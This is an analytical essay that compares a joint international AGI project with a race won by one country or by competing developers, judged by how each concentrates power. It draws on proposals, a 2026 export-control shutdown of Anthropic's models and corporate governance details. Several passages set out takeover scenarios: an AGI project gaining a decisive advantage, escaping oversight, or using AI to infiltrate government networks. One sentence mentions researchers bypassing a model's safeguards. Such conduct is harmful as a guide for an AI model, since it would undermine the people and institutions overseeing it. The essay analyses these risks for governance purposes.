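# Does a joint AGI project concentrate power more than a race won by one country?

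## What arrangements are being compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. A handful of companies, most of them American, are trying to build it. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed that governments build it together instead, in one project with a monopoly on the most advanced AI development. Supporters say that this would stop any one country from controlling AGI alone. But a monopoly also removes rivals who might keep a developer in check, so a project designed to share power could concentrate it. Which effect is larger depends on whether, without the joint project, one country's company or government would win the race to AGI or several projects would go on competing.

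### AGI and the terms around it

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable the system must be. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite a common definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sets a higher bar in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where the system must do essentially all such tasks more cheaply than human experts. The difference affects how much power a developer has, because one whose AI does only most jobs still depends on people who can refuse to do the rest.

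Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", and his post prompted new calls for regulation.

A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models of its day. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the term for a model that takes more computing power to train than any before it and may threaten national security. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2, and another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. The data centre for a training run of that size would draw five gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of a million people, and would cost hundreds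 of billions of dollars. Few organisations can spend that much, which is one reason governments are part of the discussion.

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a thief who copies the file has in effect copied the AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing weights.

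An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems would do better research and produce still better systems, so the pace would no longer depend on how many human researchers a company can hire. Forethought illustrates the possible speeds with software improvements that make computing power 100,000 times more productive within a year, and an economy that doubles every year. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement is evidence of what insiders expect, but it does not establish how fast progress would be after that, since shortages of chips or electricity could still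 slow it.

An explosion could make a small lead very valuable. Two projects six months apart are nearly equal when progress is slow, but if progress is fast enough, six months could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, includes the questions of how a US national project might achieve such an advantage and how it would recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. A note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that after a large enough explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it.

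### The arrangements

A joint project is an AGI project that several governments sponsor and oversee, and whose members agree not to build frontier AI outside it. The ban on outside work is essential to the comparison because without it the project would be one more competitor in the race.

A joint project's membership could be narrow or wide. A coalition of democracies might include the United States, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and a few others, which would jointly pay for a set of enormous data centres, hire an AI company to train the models, and vote on which of them to release. A worldwide body would rest on a treaty open to every state, and might keep its researchers and machines on one guarded site in a neutral country. The Global Governance Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* describes a body backed by the United Nations, the engineers' association IEEE, and a group of governments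 and companies. Forethought considers a UN-led project more legitimate than a coalition but less feasible, and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

A national winner is a company or government project under a single state's jurisdiction that wins the race to AGI. Suppose an American company automates its research a few months before its rivals do. The rivals fall further behind each month, and the company's executives end up deciding how the world's strongest AI is used, within whatever limits American law sets and the government enforces. A government could also win directly by gathering chips and researchers from its companies into a secure state programme. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* records.

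With competing projects, several developers of similar strength remain and none can dominate the others. For example, four or five companies in more than one country might release comparable systems within months of each other, so that a hospital or ministry turned away by one could buy from another. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late November 2026, OpenAI says it prefers this outcome to a race with a sole winner, on the ground that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI is one of the competitors and has an interest in being left to compete. Its preference is also weak evidence about whether the field would stay balanced if one company's research suddenly accelerated.

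Real projects will not always fit these descriptions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, would have a group of "bridge powers" pool their resources to preserve their sovereignty and gain more influence over AI governance. The partnership would include several governments but have no monopoly, so it would be one of the competing projects if American and Chinese developers carried on. One arrangement can also turn into another. A competitive field becomes a national victory if one developer gets far enough ahead, and a joint project becomes something close to a national victory if a single member takes it over.

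### Where the joint project comes from

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023) describes several bodies that governments might create. They include a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety work.

The MAGIC proposal, published in October of that year, went considerably further. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed that a treaty-based consortium be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing providers to block any training run above a threshold, with 10^24 operations as the suggested limit. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used about twenty times that, so the ban would have immediately affected existing frontier work. Members would also restrict exports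 of AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The consortium would start from models at about the level of GPT-4, look for safer designs, and stop building whenever it could not show that the next step was safe.

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted all countries to be able to join and share the benefits. Because wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, they suggested broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. This compromise is awkward for anyone worried about power, because many states would give up the right to build advanced AI while a much smaller group worked with it. They don't address whether a worldwide moratorium is politically feasible. Miotti, one of the paper's three authors, has since shifted his emphasis and calls on governments to ban superintelligence in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still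 Can* (2026).

Much of the wider discussion uses the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. The phrase has no settled meaning. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found numerous overlapping and competing descriptions and sorted them into five concepts. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* uses the phrase for a European institution that builds trustworthy AI, while Chatham House discusses a version that would coordinate international research on AI safety. Neither purpose requires a monopoly on frontier development. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the phrase for something nearer to a joint AGI project, in which the leading developers pool their work. He concedes that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that companies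 and governments would have reason to accept. Someone who supports a "CERN for AI" therefore may not support a joint project with a monopoly.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks CERN is a poor model for a joint AGI project. Rival states can work together on particle physics because it has few military uses, while frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset. He considers the F-35 fighter a closer parallel. An American company builds the aircraft, and allied governments share the cost in tiers that affect how much technology they receive and how early they get access. He proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, without China.

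Belfield ranked this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership came first on five, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. One of the five was resistance to misuse, which for Belfield includes using AI to concentrate power within a democracy. The national project came last on that criterion. The rankings are one researcher's judgement, and Belfield says the field has reached no consensus.

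Forethought's January 2026 series includes a much more specific plan, "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and it supports a joint project only tentatively. It says a joint project would limit the power of any individual country more tightly than a project run by the US government alone. But it lists concentration and abuse of power among the possible drawbacks of a joint project compared with regulated private companies. A joint project may therefore spread power or concentrate it, depending on which alternative it replaces.

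### The position in December 2026

Competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, still lead AI development. No joint AGI project exists, and the international initiatives of recent months have had other aims. In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to use "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, to speed up scientific discovery and give researchers more access to advanced computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). The plan does not commit them to build AGI together.

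Other governments have concentrated on common rules. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that on 21 September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester" accord on keeping AI under human control. The accord remains a British proposal, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's suggestion, made the same day, that developers keep competing but agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.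 All of these proposals would leave separate developers to build AI.

The US government has moved closer to the AI companies. Trump has created a federal Super Intelligence Force (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Company leaders have signed an accord on self-regulation with him, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), which also mentions his talks on AI with Xi Jinping. The Justice Department now has its own task force, which Bracewell expects to coordinate law enforcement and help protect American AI from foreign misuse (*The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

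A government intervention earlier in the year went further than any of this. Persuasion's June 2026 opinion essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, recounts how the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, which forced the company to disable both. The essay argues for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral source. If its account is right, though, a government can already decide who may use a private company's AI without owning any of it.

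### Three tests

The arrangements differ in who controls the AI, meaning who must agree before a project trains, releases or uses a system, and who can block it from doing so. Treaties, company charters and national law set the formal rules.

Formal control can fail, so a second test is how easily one state, group or person could capture the project, making it serve them instead of those it formally answers to. A joint project might give every member a vote and still do badly on this test if the state that houses its data centres could seize them.

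The remaining test is reversibility, meaning how far the people who live under an arrangement can later change or end it, and how hard that would be. Members can leave an ordinary international organisation, and regulators can break up an ordinary company. After an intelligence explosion, both remedies might fail, because a project with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need the cooperation of the governments that set it up.

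## What does it mean for power over AI to be concentrated?

Power over AI has three parts, and it is possible to have one without the others. Capability is having the strongest systems, including the model weights, chips and staff needed to build and run them. Decision authority is control over what is done with those systems, such as whether to train a larger one or which customers to refuse. Access is being able to use them. A hospital that subscribes to an AI service has access but little else, while a regulator may be able to forbid a release without being able to train a model itself. So when supporters say that a joint project would "share" AI, it matters which of these its members would get.

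### Access without control

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four different aims behind AI companies' promises to democratise the technology. A company may want more people to use AI, to help develop it, to share in the profits, or to influence the rules.

Letting more people use AI spreads access, while letting more people develop it comes closer to spreading capability. For instance, more than 1,000 volunteers worked for a year to create the language model BLOOM, with French government funding and coordination from the company Hugging Face. Giving more people influence over the rules spreads decision authority. Sharing profits doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because a country could receive a yearly payment from an AI company and still be unable to use, build or veto anything.

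Seger and colleagues put decision authority ahead of the other aims. If the public had a real say, it might choose to restrict access, as it already does with some medicines. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it directly, and someone could use it to design poisons. A designated operator could run it under public control and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. Many people would then share the benefits of the AI and authority over it, even though very few had access to it.

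Millions of people can also gain access to an AI system without having any say in the decision to release it. Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended this as an alternative to control by "a centralised, unelected entity". But as Seger and colleagues point out, he was defending a way of spreading the technology and did not address who should decide whether to release it.

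A developer's authority over a model can also fail once others have copies. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case, but someone leaked them to the public within about a week. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model after the developer withdraws permission, whereas someone who uses it through an application programming interface (API), which sends each request to the developer's machines, loses access as soon as the developer closes the connection.

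According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls and national AI capability, the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of frontier computing power, and American or Chinese developers built all fifty of the highest-ranked models. Almost every other state relies on APIs and cloud services.

Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, ask how the countries they call the "Global AI Majority", mainly in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia, could improve their position. Voice is close to what decision authority means here, and a lack of voice has different remedies from a lack of access. Better internet connections would help people use AI without giving their government a say in how a foreign company trains it. Stronger regional bodies might give governments that say, but would not supply chips. The options Adan and colleagues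 consider range from building models at home, which would add a lot of capability, to secure arrangements for using models that others have deployed, which would add little.

A state can also have authority without capability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate about them. A jurisdiction with a large market might refuse to admit a model until the developer supplies evidence that the model is safe. But this authority applies only after someone else has decided to create the model, and it is weaker if the developer would rather give up the market than comply.

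### Counting the holders

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of everyone in a market. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up to 1, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index H equals 1 when one holder has everything and 1/n when n holders have equal shares. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of holders, meaning the number of equal holders that would produce the same index.

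Suppose three rivals have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the world's frontier computing power. The index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the effective number of holders is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. This is less than three because squaring gives extra weight to the largest share. If a joint project replaces all three, the index rises to 1 and the effective number falls to one. This is true whether two governments or 190 sit on the project's board, because the index here measures capability, while board seats give governments decision authority.

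Belfield expects the allied partnership he proposes to reduce the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the four were equal, the index would rise from 0.25 to 1. A joint project would cause less of that increase if rising costs would have reduced the field to two companies anyway.

The answer also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. If the three rivals in the example are all American companies, there are 2.6 effective holders by company but only one by jurisdiction. The estimate that the United States and China together have 90 per cent of frontier computing power counts by country. If they split it evenly and the rest of the world counts as a single holder, there are about 2.4 effective holders. If the split is 75 to 15, there are about 1.7. Neither figure accounts for how many companies compete inside each country, which matters a great deal to a customer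 whom one company has turned away.

Shares can also shift quickly. Suppose the leader in the example automates its research and makes its computing power ten times as productive, while the other two only double theirs. Their shares of effective computing power become roughly 83, 10 and 7 per cent, and the effective number of holders drops from 2.6 to 1.4, even though each still has the same chips. An index that shows low concentration at the start of an intelligence explosion could therefore be out of date within months.

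The index is misleading when the shares are votes, because voting power also depends on the decision rule and on which coalitions are possible. Suppose the three rivals join a project with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the votes, and a decision needs more than half. The largest member can't pass anything alone, but the others can't pass anything without it. Moving one percentage point from the second member to the first barely changes the index, from 0.380 to 0.384, but it lets the first member decide everything. With votes of 49, 49 and 2 per cent, the index corresponds to about two holders, but any two members make a majority, so all three are equally able to turn a losing side into a winning one.

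### A monopoly confined to pre-training

A single project has an index of 1 on capability, so anyone who wants both a single project and widely spread power has to spread power through something other than capability. Tom Davidson, who with Rose Hadshar has argued against centralising Western AGI development, has suggested a way to do this.

A model first acquires general abilities from an enormous amount of data in pre-training, the stage that usually takes the most computing power. Post-training then turns it into something people can use, such as an assistant that follows instructions. Davidson would let a single project pre-train the models and test them for catastrophic risks. The project could do only the post-training that this work requires. More than five competing companies would adapt the models for particular uses, build products around them and sell access.

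The project would hold nearly all the capability, yet a hospital could still choose among several AI suppliers. Because the project would sell nothing to the public, it could not charge monopoly prices, and its charter would bar it from using its AI to lobby politicians or sway public opinion. Western developers would also stop racing one another to pre-train stronger models, though a race with other countries could continue. Davidson is tentative and says more work is needed to establish whether anyone could reliably hold the project to its limits.

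The limits would depend partly on how quickly the project shared its models. If software improved steadily at the pace in Forethought's illustration, 100,000-fold in a year, withholding a model for one month would put the companies behind by a factor of about 2.6, and withholding it for six months would put them behind by a factor of about 300. A delay that looks like ordinary caution today, perhaps for safety testing, could give the project a decisive advantage. The project would need a release deadline that someone outside it could enforce.

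A second difficulty is checking how the project uses its AI in the meantime. Davidson's limits would allow it to make AI agents that do AI research, since it needs them to improve its models. These agents could set off an intelligence explosion, and an agent good enough to do that research could probably also search for weaknesses in other people's computers or plan a political campaign. Inspectors would have to understand what the project's machines were doing in enough detail to tell permitted research from everything else. They would probably need advanced AI to help them, and if the project were the only developer, they would have to get that AI from the project they were inspecting.

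The companies would also need lasting access to the models. If each company received a copy of the weights, it could keep serving customers during a dispute with the project, but every copy would be another target for thieves. If the project kept the weights and let the companies use the models on its servers, theft would be harder, but the project could cut off any company it chose, so access would stay wide only as long as the project allowed it.

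Even if a project kept to its limits, the governments that created it could widen its charter if they wanted it to build weapons or surveillance tools. The companies would have little power to object, since they couldn't get a frontier model elsewhere. They would also remain subject to the governments of the countries where they operated, which could restrict access without going through the project.

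### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government restricted access in this way to models that a private company had built. The company's statements and several news reports confirm the basic facts in Persuasion's essay on the episode.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

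The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence where the published rules had not required one. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

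Fable 5 was shut down less than five hours after the letter arrived. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had a script send the model a greeting about once a minute. It answered at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and was unavailable by 9:59. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and users worldwide could use the model again from 1 July.

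The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. If that is true, the order is hard to explain as a way to protect anyone, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that claim. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which the published accounts don't include.

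Anthropic's capability barely changed during those 18 days, because it kept its weights and computing power. It temporarily lost the authority to decide who could use its product, so its customers lost access. The government had no frontier model of its own and needed only jurisdiction over Anthropic and Anthropic's willingness to obey. Anthropic's foreign staff also could not use the models they had helped to build. An order with the same wording would be far more disruptive in a joint project with researchers from a dozen countries.

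The government kept some of that authority after access returned. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to assign staff and computing power to joint work. Some of this continued earlier voluntary testing, so the order did not cause all of it. But the order also affected other companies. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

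*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay on whether middle powers should build their own frontier AI, argues that Washington acted for domestic reasons and cut off its allies as "mere collateral damage". Leicht is inferring the motives, but American organisations did get Mythos 5 back first, which supports the broader point. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a government could restore access selectively and use it as a diplomatic tool.

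There were limits to what the letter could do. Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model at all. The letter covered two models, and Anthropic's others stayed available throughout. The government also could not have used it to recall weights that people abroad had already downloaded, or to close a Chinese company's service. Competition gave users some protection because they could switch to another system. They would have had less if the government had sent the same letter to every leading American developer on the same day.

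The episode also depended on a developer that had too much to lose by disobeying. Anthropic needs courts, banks, electricity and customers, and it complied the same evening. Leicht considers a future in which frontier systems make their owners as powerful as any nation, and concludes that a country would then have to own such a system or depend on the goodwill of those who do. He normally doubts that things will go that far. If they did, the developer could choose whether to obey a letter from the Commerce Department, and whoever held the capability could also take the authority and the access.

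### The arrangements on each dimension

The table describes each arrangement before any such collapse. A question mark means the entry depends on future conduct or on rules governments have not yet written.

| Arrangement | Capability | Decision authority | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | One holder | Several governments on paper; perhaps fewer in practice (?) | As wide or narrow as the members choose (?) |
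| Single project confined to pre-training | One holder for frontier models; several companies adapt them | The project's sponsors, with competing companies deciding on products (?) | Wide, for as long as the project shares its models promptly (?) |
| National winner | One holder | One company, one government or a mixture of the two (?) | Whatever the winner and its government allow (?) |
| Competing projects | Several holders, unless one pulls far ahead (?) | Several companies, but possibly only one or two governments | Wide, because users can change supplier; narrower if one government controls most of the suppliers (?) |

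## Does it matter whether the national winner is a company or a government?

A company that won the race to AGI would still be subject to a government, at least at first, while only other countries could restrain a government that won. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) concludes from this that a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, but that company rule would probably be worse. Forethought holds the paper's views on governance only weakly.

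### The case for and against a private winner

The board of the project that builds an AGI is the obvious candidate to decide what values and instructions the AGI follows. After a large intelligence explosion, the same board would control a superintelligence. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly or disarm other powers without bloodshed, though it calls these examples speculative.

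A private company would have the most trouble getting that far. Its government starts with far more force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over or threaten to. Other countries trying to restrain a government project would have to threaten war, or withhold parts that chipmaking depends on, until the leading country shared its model weights. Both are much riskier than a government taking over a company.

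If a company did succeed, its AI might obey the chief executive, which would probably mean autocracy. The AI might instead obey the company's formal rules, but the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore both. Even if the rules held, a small group of shareholders would in effect govern everyone else. Democratic governments at least have experience of controlling political power, and a better claim to exercise it.

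Whether a private race is safer depends on how likely the winner is to dominate the world and how bad its rule would be. If a company had a 1 in 20 chance of dominating the world and a government had a 1 in 5 chance, company rule would have to be more than four times as bad to make the private race riskier. Nobody knows the real numbers. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a government stops a company by seizing it, which would give the government the AGI. Forethought expects the state to intervene this way, producing a hasty project that no other country helped to design. Company rule is therefore unlikely partly because the company's own government might take the AGI and use it to dominate the world.

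### Could the government still step in?

To restrain a company, a government has to act before the company can resist, and it may not notice an intelligence explosion in time. A company could use its best models for its own research for months before releasing them, so officials who tested only finished products would see the explosion late.

Officials would also have to decide quickly. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues that ordinary regulation could not keep up with very fast progress. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgement because it can't be run by issuing rules. Governments do have faster tools, such as the export-control letter sent to Anthropic. But officials would have little evidence if they acted early, and their order might fail if they waited for more.

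A government has an advantage over a company on its own territory because it can cut off electricity to data centres and arrest executives, and better software does not immediately give the company soldiers or factories. Officials would probably notice a private army, but they might not notice a company using its AI to break into government networks or to win over the people who would have to approve seizing the company.

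The government could also come to depend on the company. In early 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote "We don't need it", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The agencies could buy from other companies, but if one company's rivals had fallen far behind, the same order would mean giving up the best AI for defence and intelligence. Officials might even be using that company's AI to advise them on whether to seize the company. The government's advantage is therefore strong at the start of an intelligence explosion but could be gone by the end.

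### Who would the company answer to?

Anthropic had to publish the rules for who controls it before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can appoint four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Ordinary shareholders together have the remaining 49.9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

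The ordinary shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders in a simple majority vote. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so if a majority is enough, four founders can control its use.

Forethought's prediction only partly fits Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has one of the seven founders' votes, and even a very large outside investor has little say. But the trust can dismiss Amodei only through the directors it chooses, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether a model was safe to release. After a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes in *Anthropic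 Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The trust is meant to have five members, so about a dozen people hold the decisive votes. This spreads power more widely than rule by one executive, but much less widely than a democracy. The arrangement also works only while people enforce it. If AGI did most of the company's work, executives would need less cooperation from their staff and could more easily ignore a vote by the trust.

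### How company and state merge

Export controls are only one way a government can direct a company it does not own. Bostrom gives the example of American arms makers such as Lockheed Martin. The government usually owns no shares in them, but it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance and stations its own staff in their plants. It can also block foreign investors from buying a controlling stake. Under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, it can make companies put government orders first and disclose what they can produce.

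A government can also use contracts to put pressure on a company. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some offensive military uses of its tools, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays reporting by Politico. A federal court ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation, if the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investors' guide, is right. Even so, Anthropic's prospectus warns of "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Newsbeast adds that the listed risks include visa decisions affecting the company's employees.

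Part-ownership would give the government less control than it seems to. If the government bought 5 per cent of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would have about 2.5 per cent of the general votes. Buying half of the ordinary shares would give it about 25 per cent of the votes, and even if it bought all of them, the founders would still have a majority. The government would receive a share of the profits but would need to use its other powers to influence a model release.

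Full nationalisation is legally possible. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the US Constitution requires "just compensation" for seized property but does not otherwise limit what the government may seize. In his simplest example, the government pays what all of a company's shares are worth and takes control. At Anthropic, it would also need the special shares held by the founders and the trust. These carry no right to profits, so a court might have to decide what control alone is worth. Porcaro thinks the government might pay far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list.

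### The American debate in 2026

In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50 per cent stake in the big AI companies and hold it in a public wealth fund. He called this a chance to "reclaim what was stolen from us" (Hale (2026), *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that he supported public equity but not a 50 per cent stake (Cappelletti and Kim (2026), *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*). The Financial Times later reported that Altman had suggested 5 per cent (Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*).

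On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes as well, in what he described as a partnership with the American public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, attributes the shift partly to anger about AI among Trump's own supporters. His administration had already acquired 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. But Intel was struggling, and a company about to win the race to AGI would be in a much better position to refuse.

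In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes. It argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas a government that owned part of the industry would have to pick which companies and technologies to support. It would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation. The argument about competition is a good one against public stakes while several developers are still in the race, but it is much weaker once one company has won, because the competition would already be over.

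In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, a column from the end of October, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes the opposite case. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying. He considers this a question of sovereignty. The Constitution requires compensation, which is an obvious obstacle, and the powers Bostrom describes under that Act cover orders and disclosure, not ownership. Ackerman also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Nationalisation would hand their AI to that same state, so it would spread power only if the public also gained more control over the government.

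So far the companies, rather than the government, have kept the initiative. In October Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund within the company, subject to stockholders' approval (Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*). The fund would share some of the profits, but Anthropic would still decide how it is governed. When Anthropic listed in November, it created no special class of shares for the government.

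Sanders has introduced a bill on public ownership, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, The New Republic's report on his 2 December Senate speech. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says he also plans to revive legislation in January that would ban superintelligence and create a federal AI department.

### Letting the world buy shares

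Bostrom's "open global investment" model would leave AGI to one or more companies but let people and governments all over the world invest in them. In his main example, a single American company sells shares to anyone, including rival powers, perhaps capping any one country's stake at 20 per cent. The US government could still stop the company from building or releasing something unsafe, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

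The plan relies on property law, which Bostrom considers better tested than any new international body. Influential people who owned shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure, and a country with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to race against it. He accepts that the investment open to rival powers today is not enough to make them give up their own projects.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be more equal than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project, 4.2 per cent of the world's population would own all of it, and the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

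That comparison is about ownership, but control can be far more concentrated. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If there were a billion ordinary shares and 1.1 million founders' shares, the founders could outvote everyone else while receiving about 0.1 per cent of the profits. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely held, but selling shares does not guarantee this, as Anthropic's listing shows.

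Shareholding would therefore mainly spread profits. It would spread decision authority only as far as the voting rules allowed. Managers would keep the capability and make the everyday decisions about what to train and whom to serve. The host state could still restrict access, and Bostrom expects it might do so even for its own citizens. If a foreign pension fund had owned part of Anthropic in June, it would have kept its shares but lost the use of Fable 5.

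Bostrom suggests placing some data centres and model weights abroad to make the host state's promises credible. Other countries might also hold keys to the American data centres, which would run only while enough of those countries sent regular signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from at least four, they would shut down only if at least six countries withheld their messages.

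Protecting companies from seizure would also protect a company whose executives are trying to take power. Forethought worries less about companies because their governments can seize them, but Bostrom would make that harder. He would still let the government regulate the company, which is enough only if the company obeys. If progress is very fast, he suggests placing officials inside the company or forming a public-private partnership, either of which would bring company and state together again.

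### When a private win is a national one

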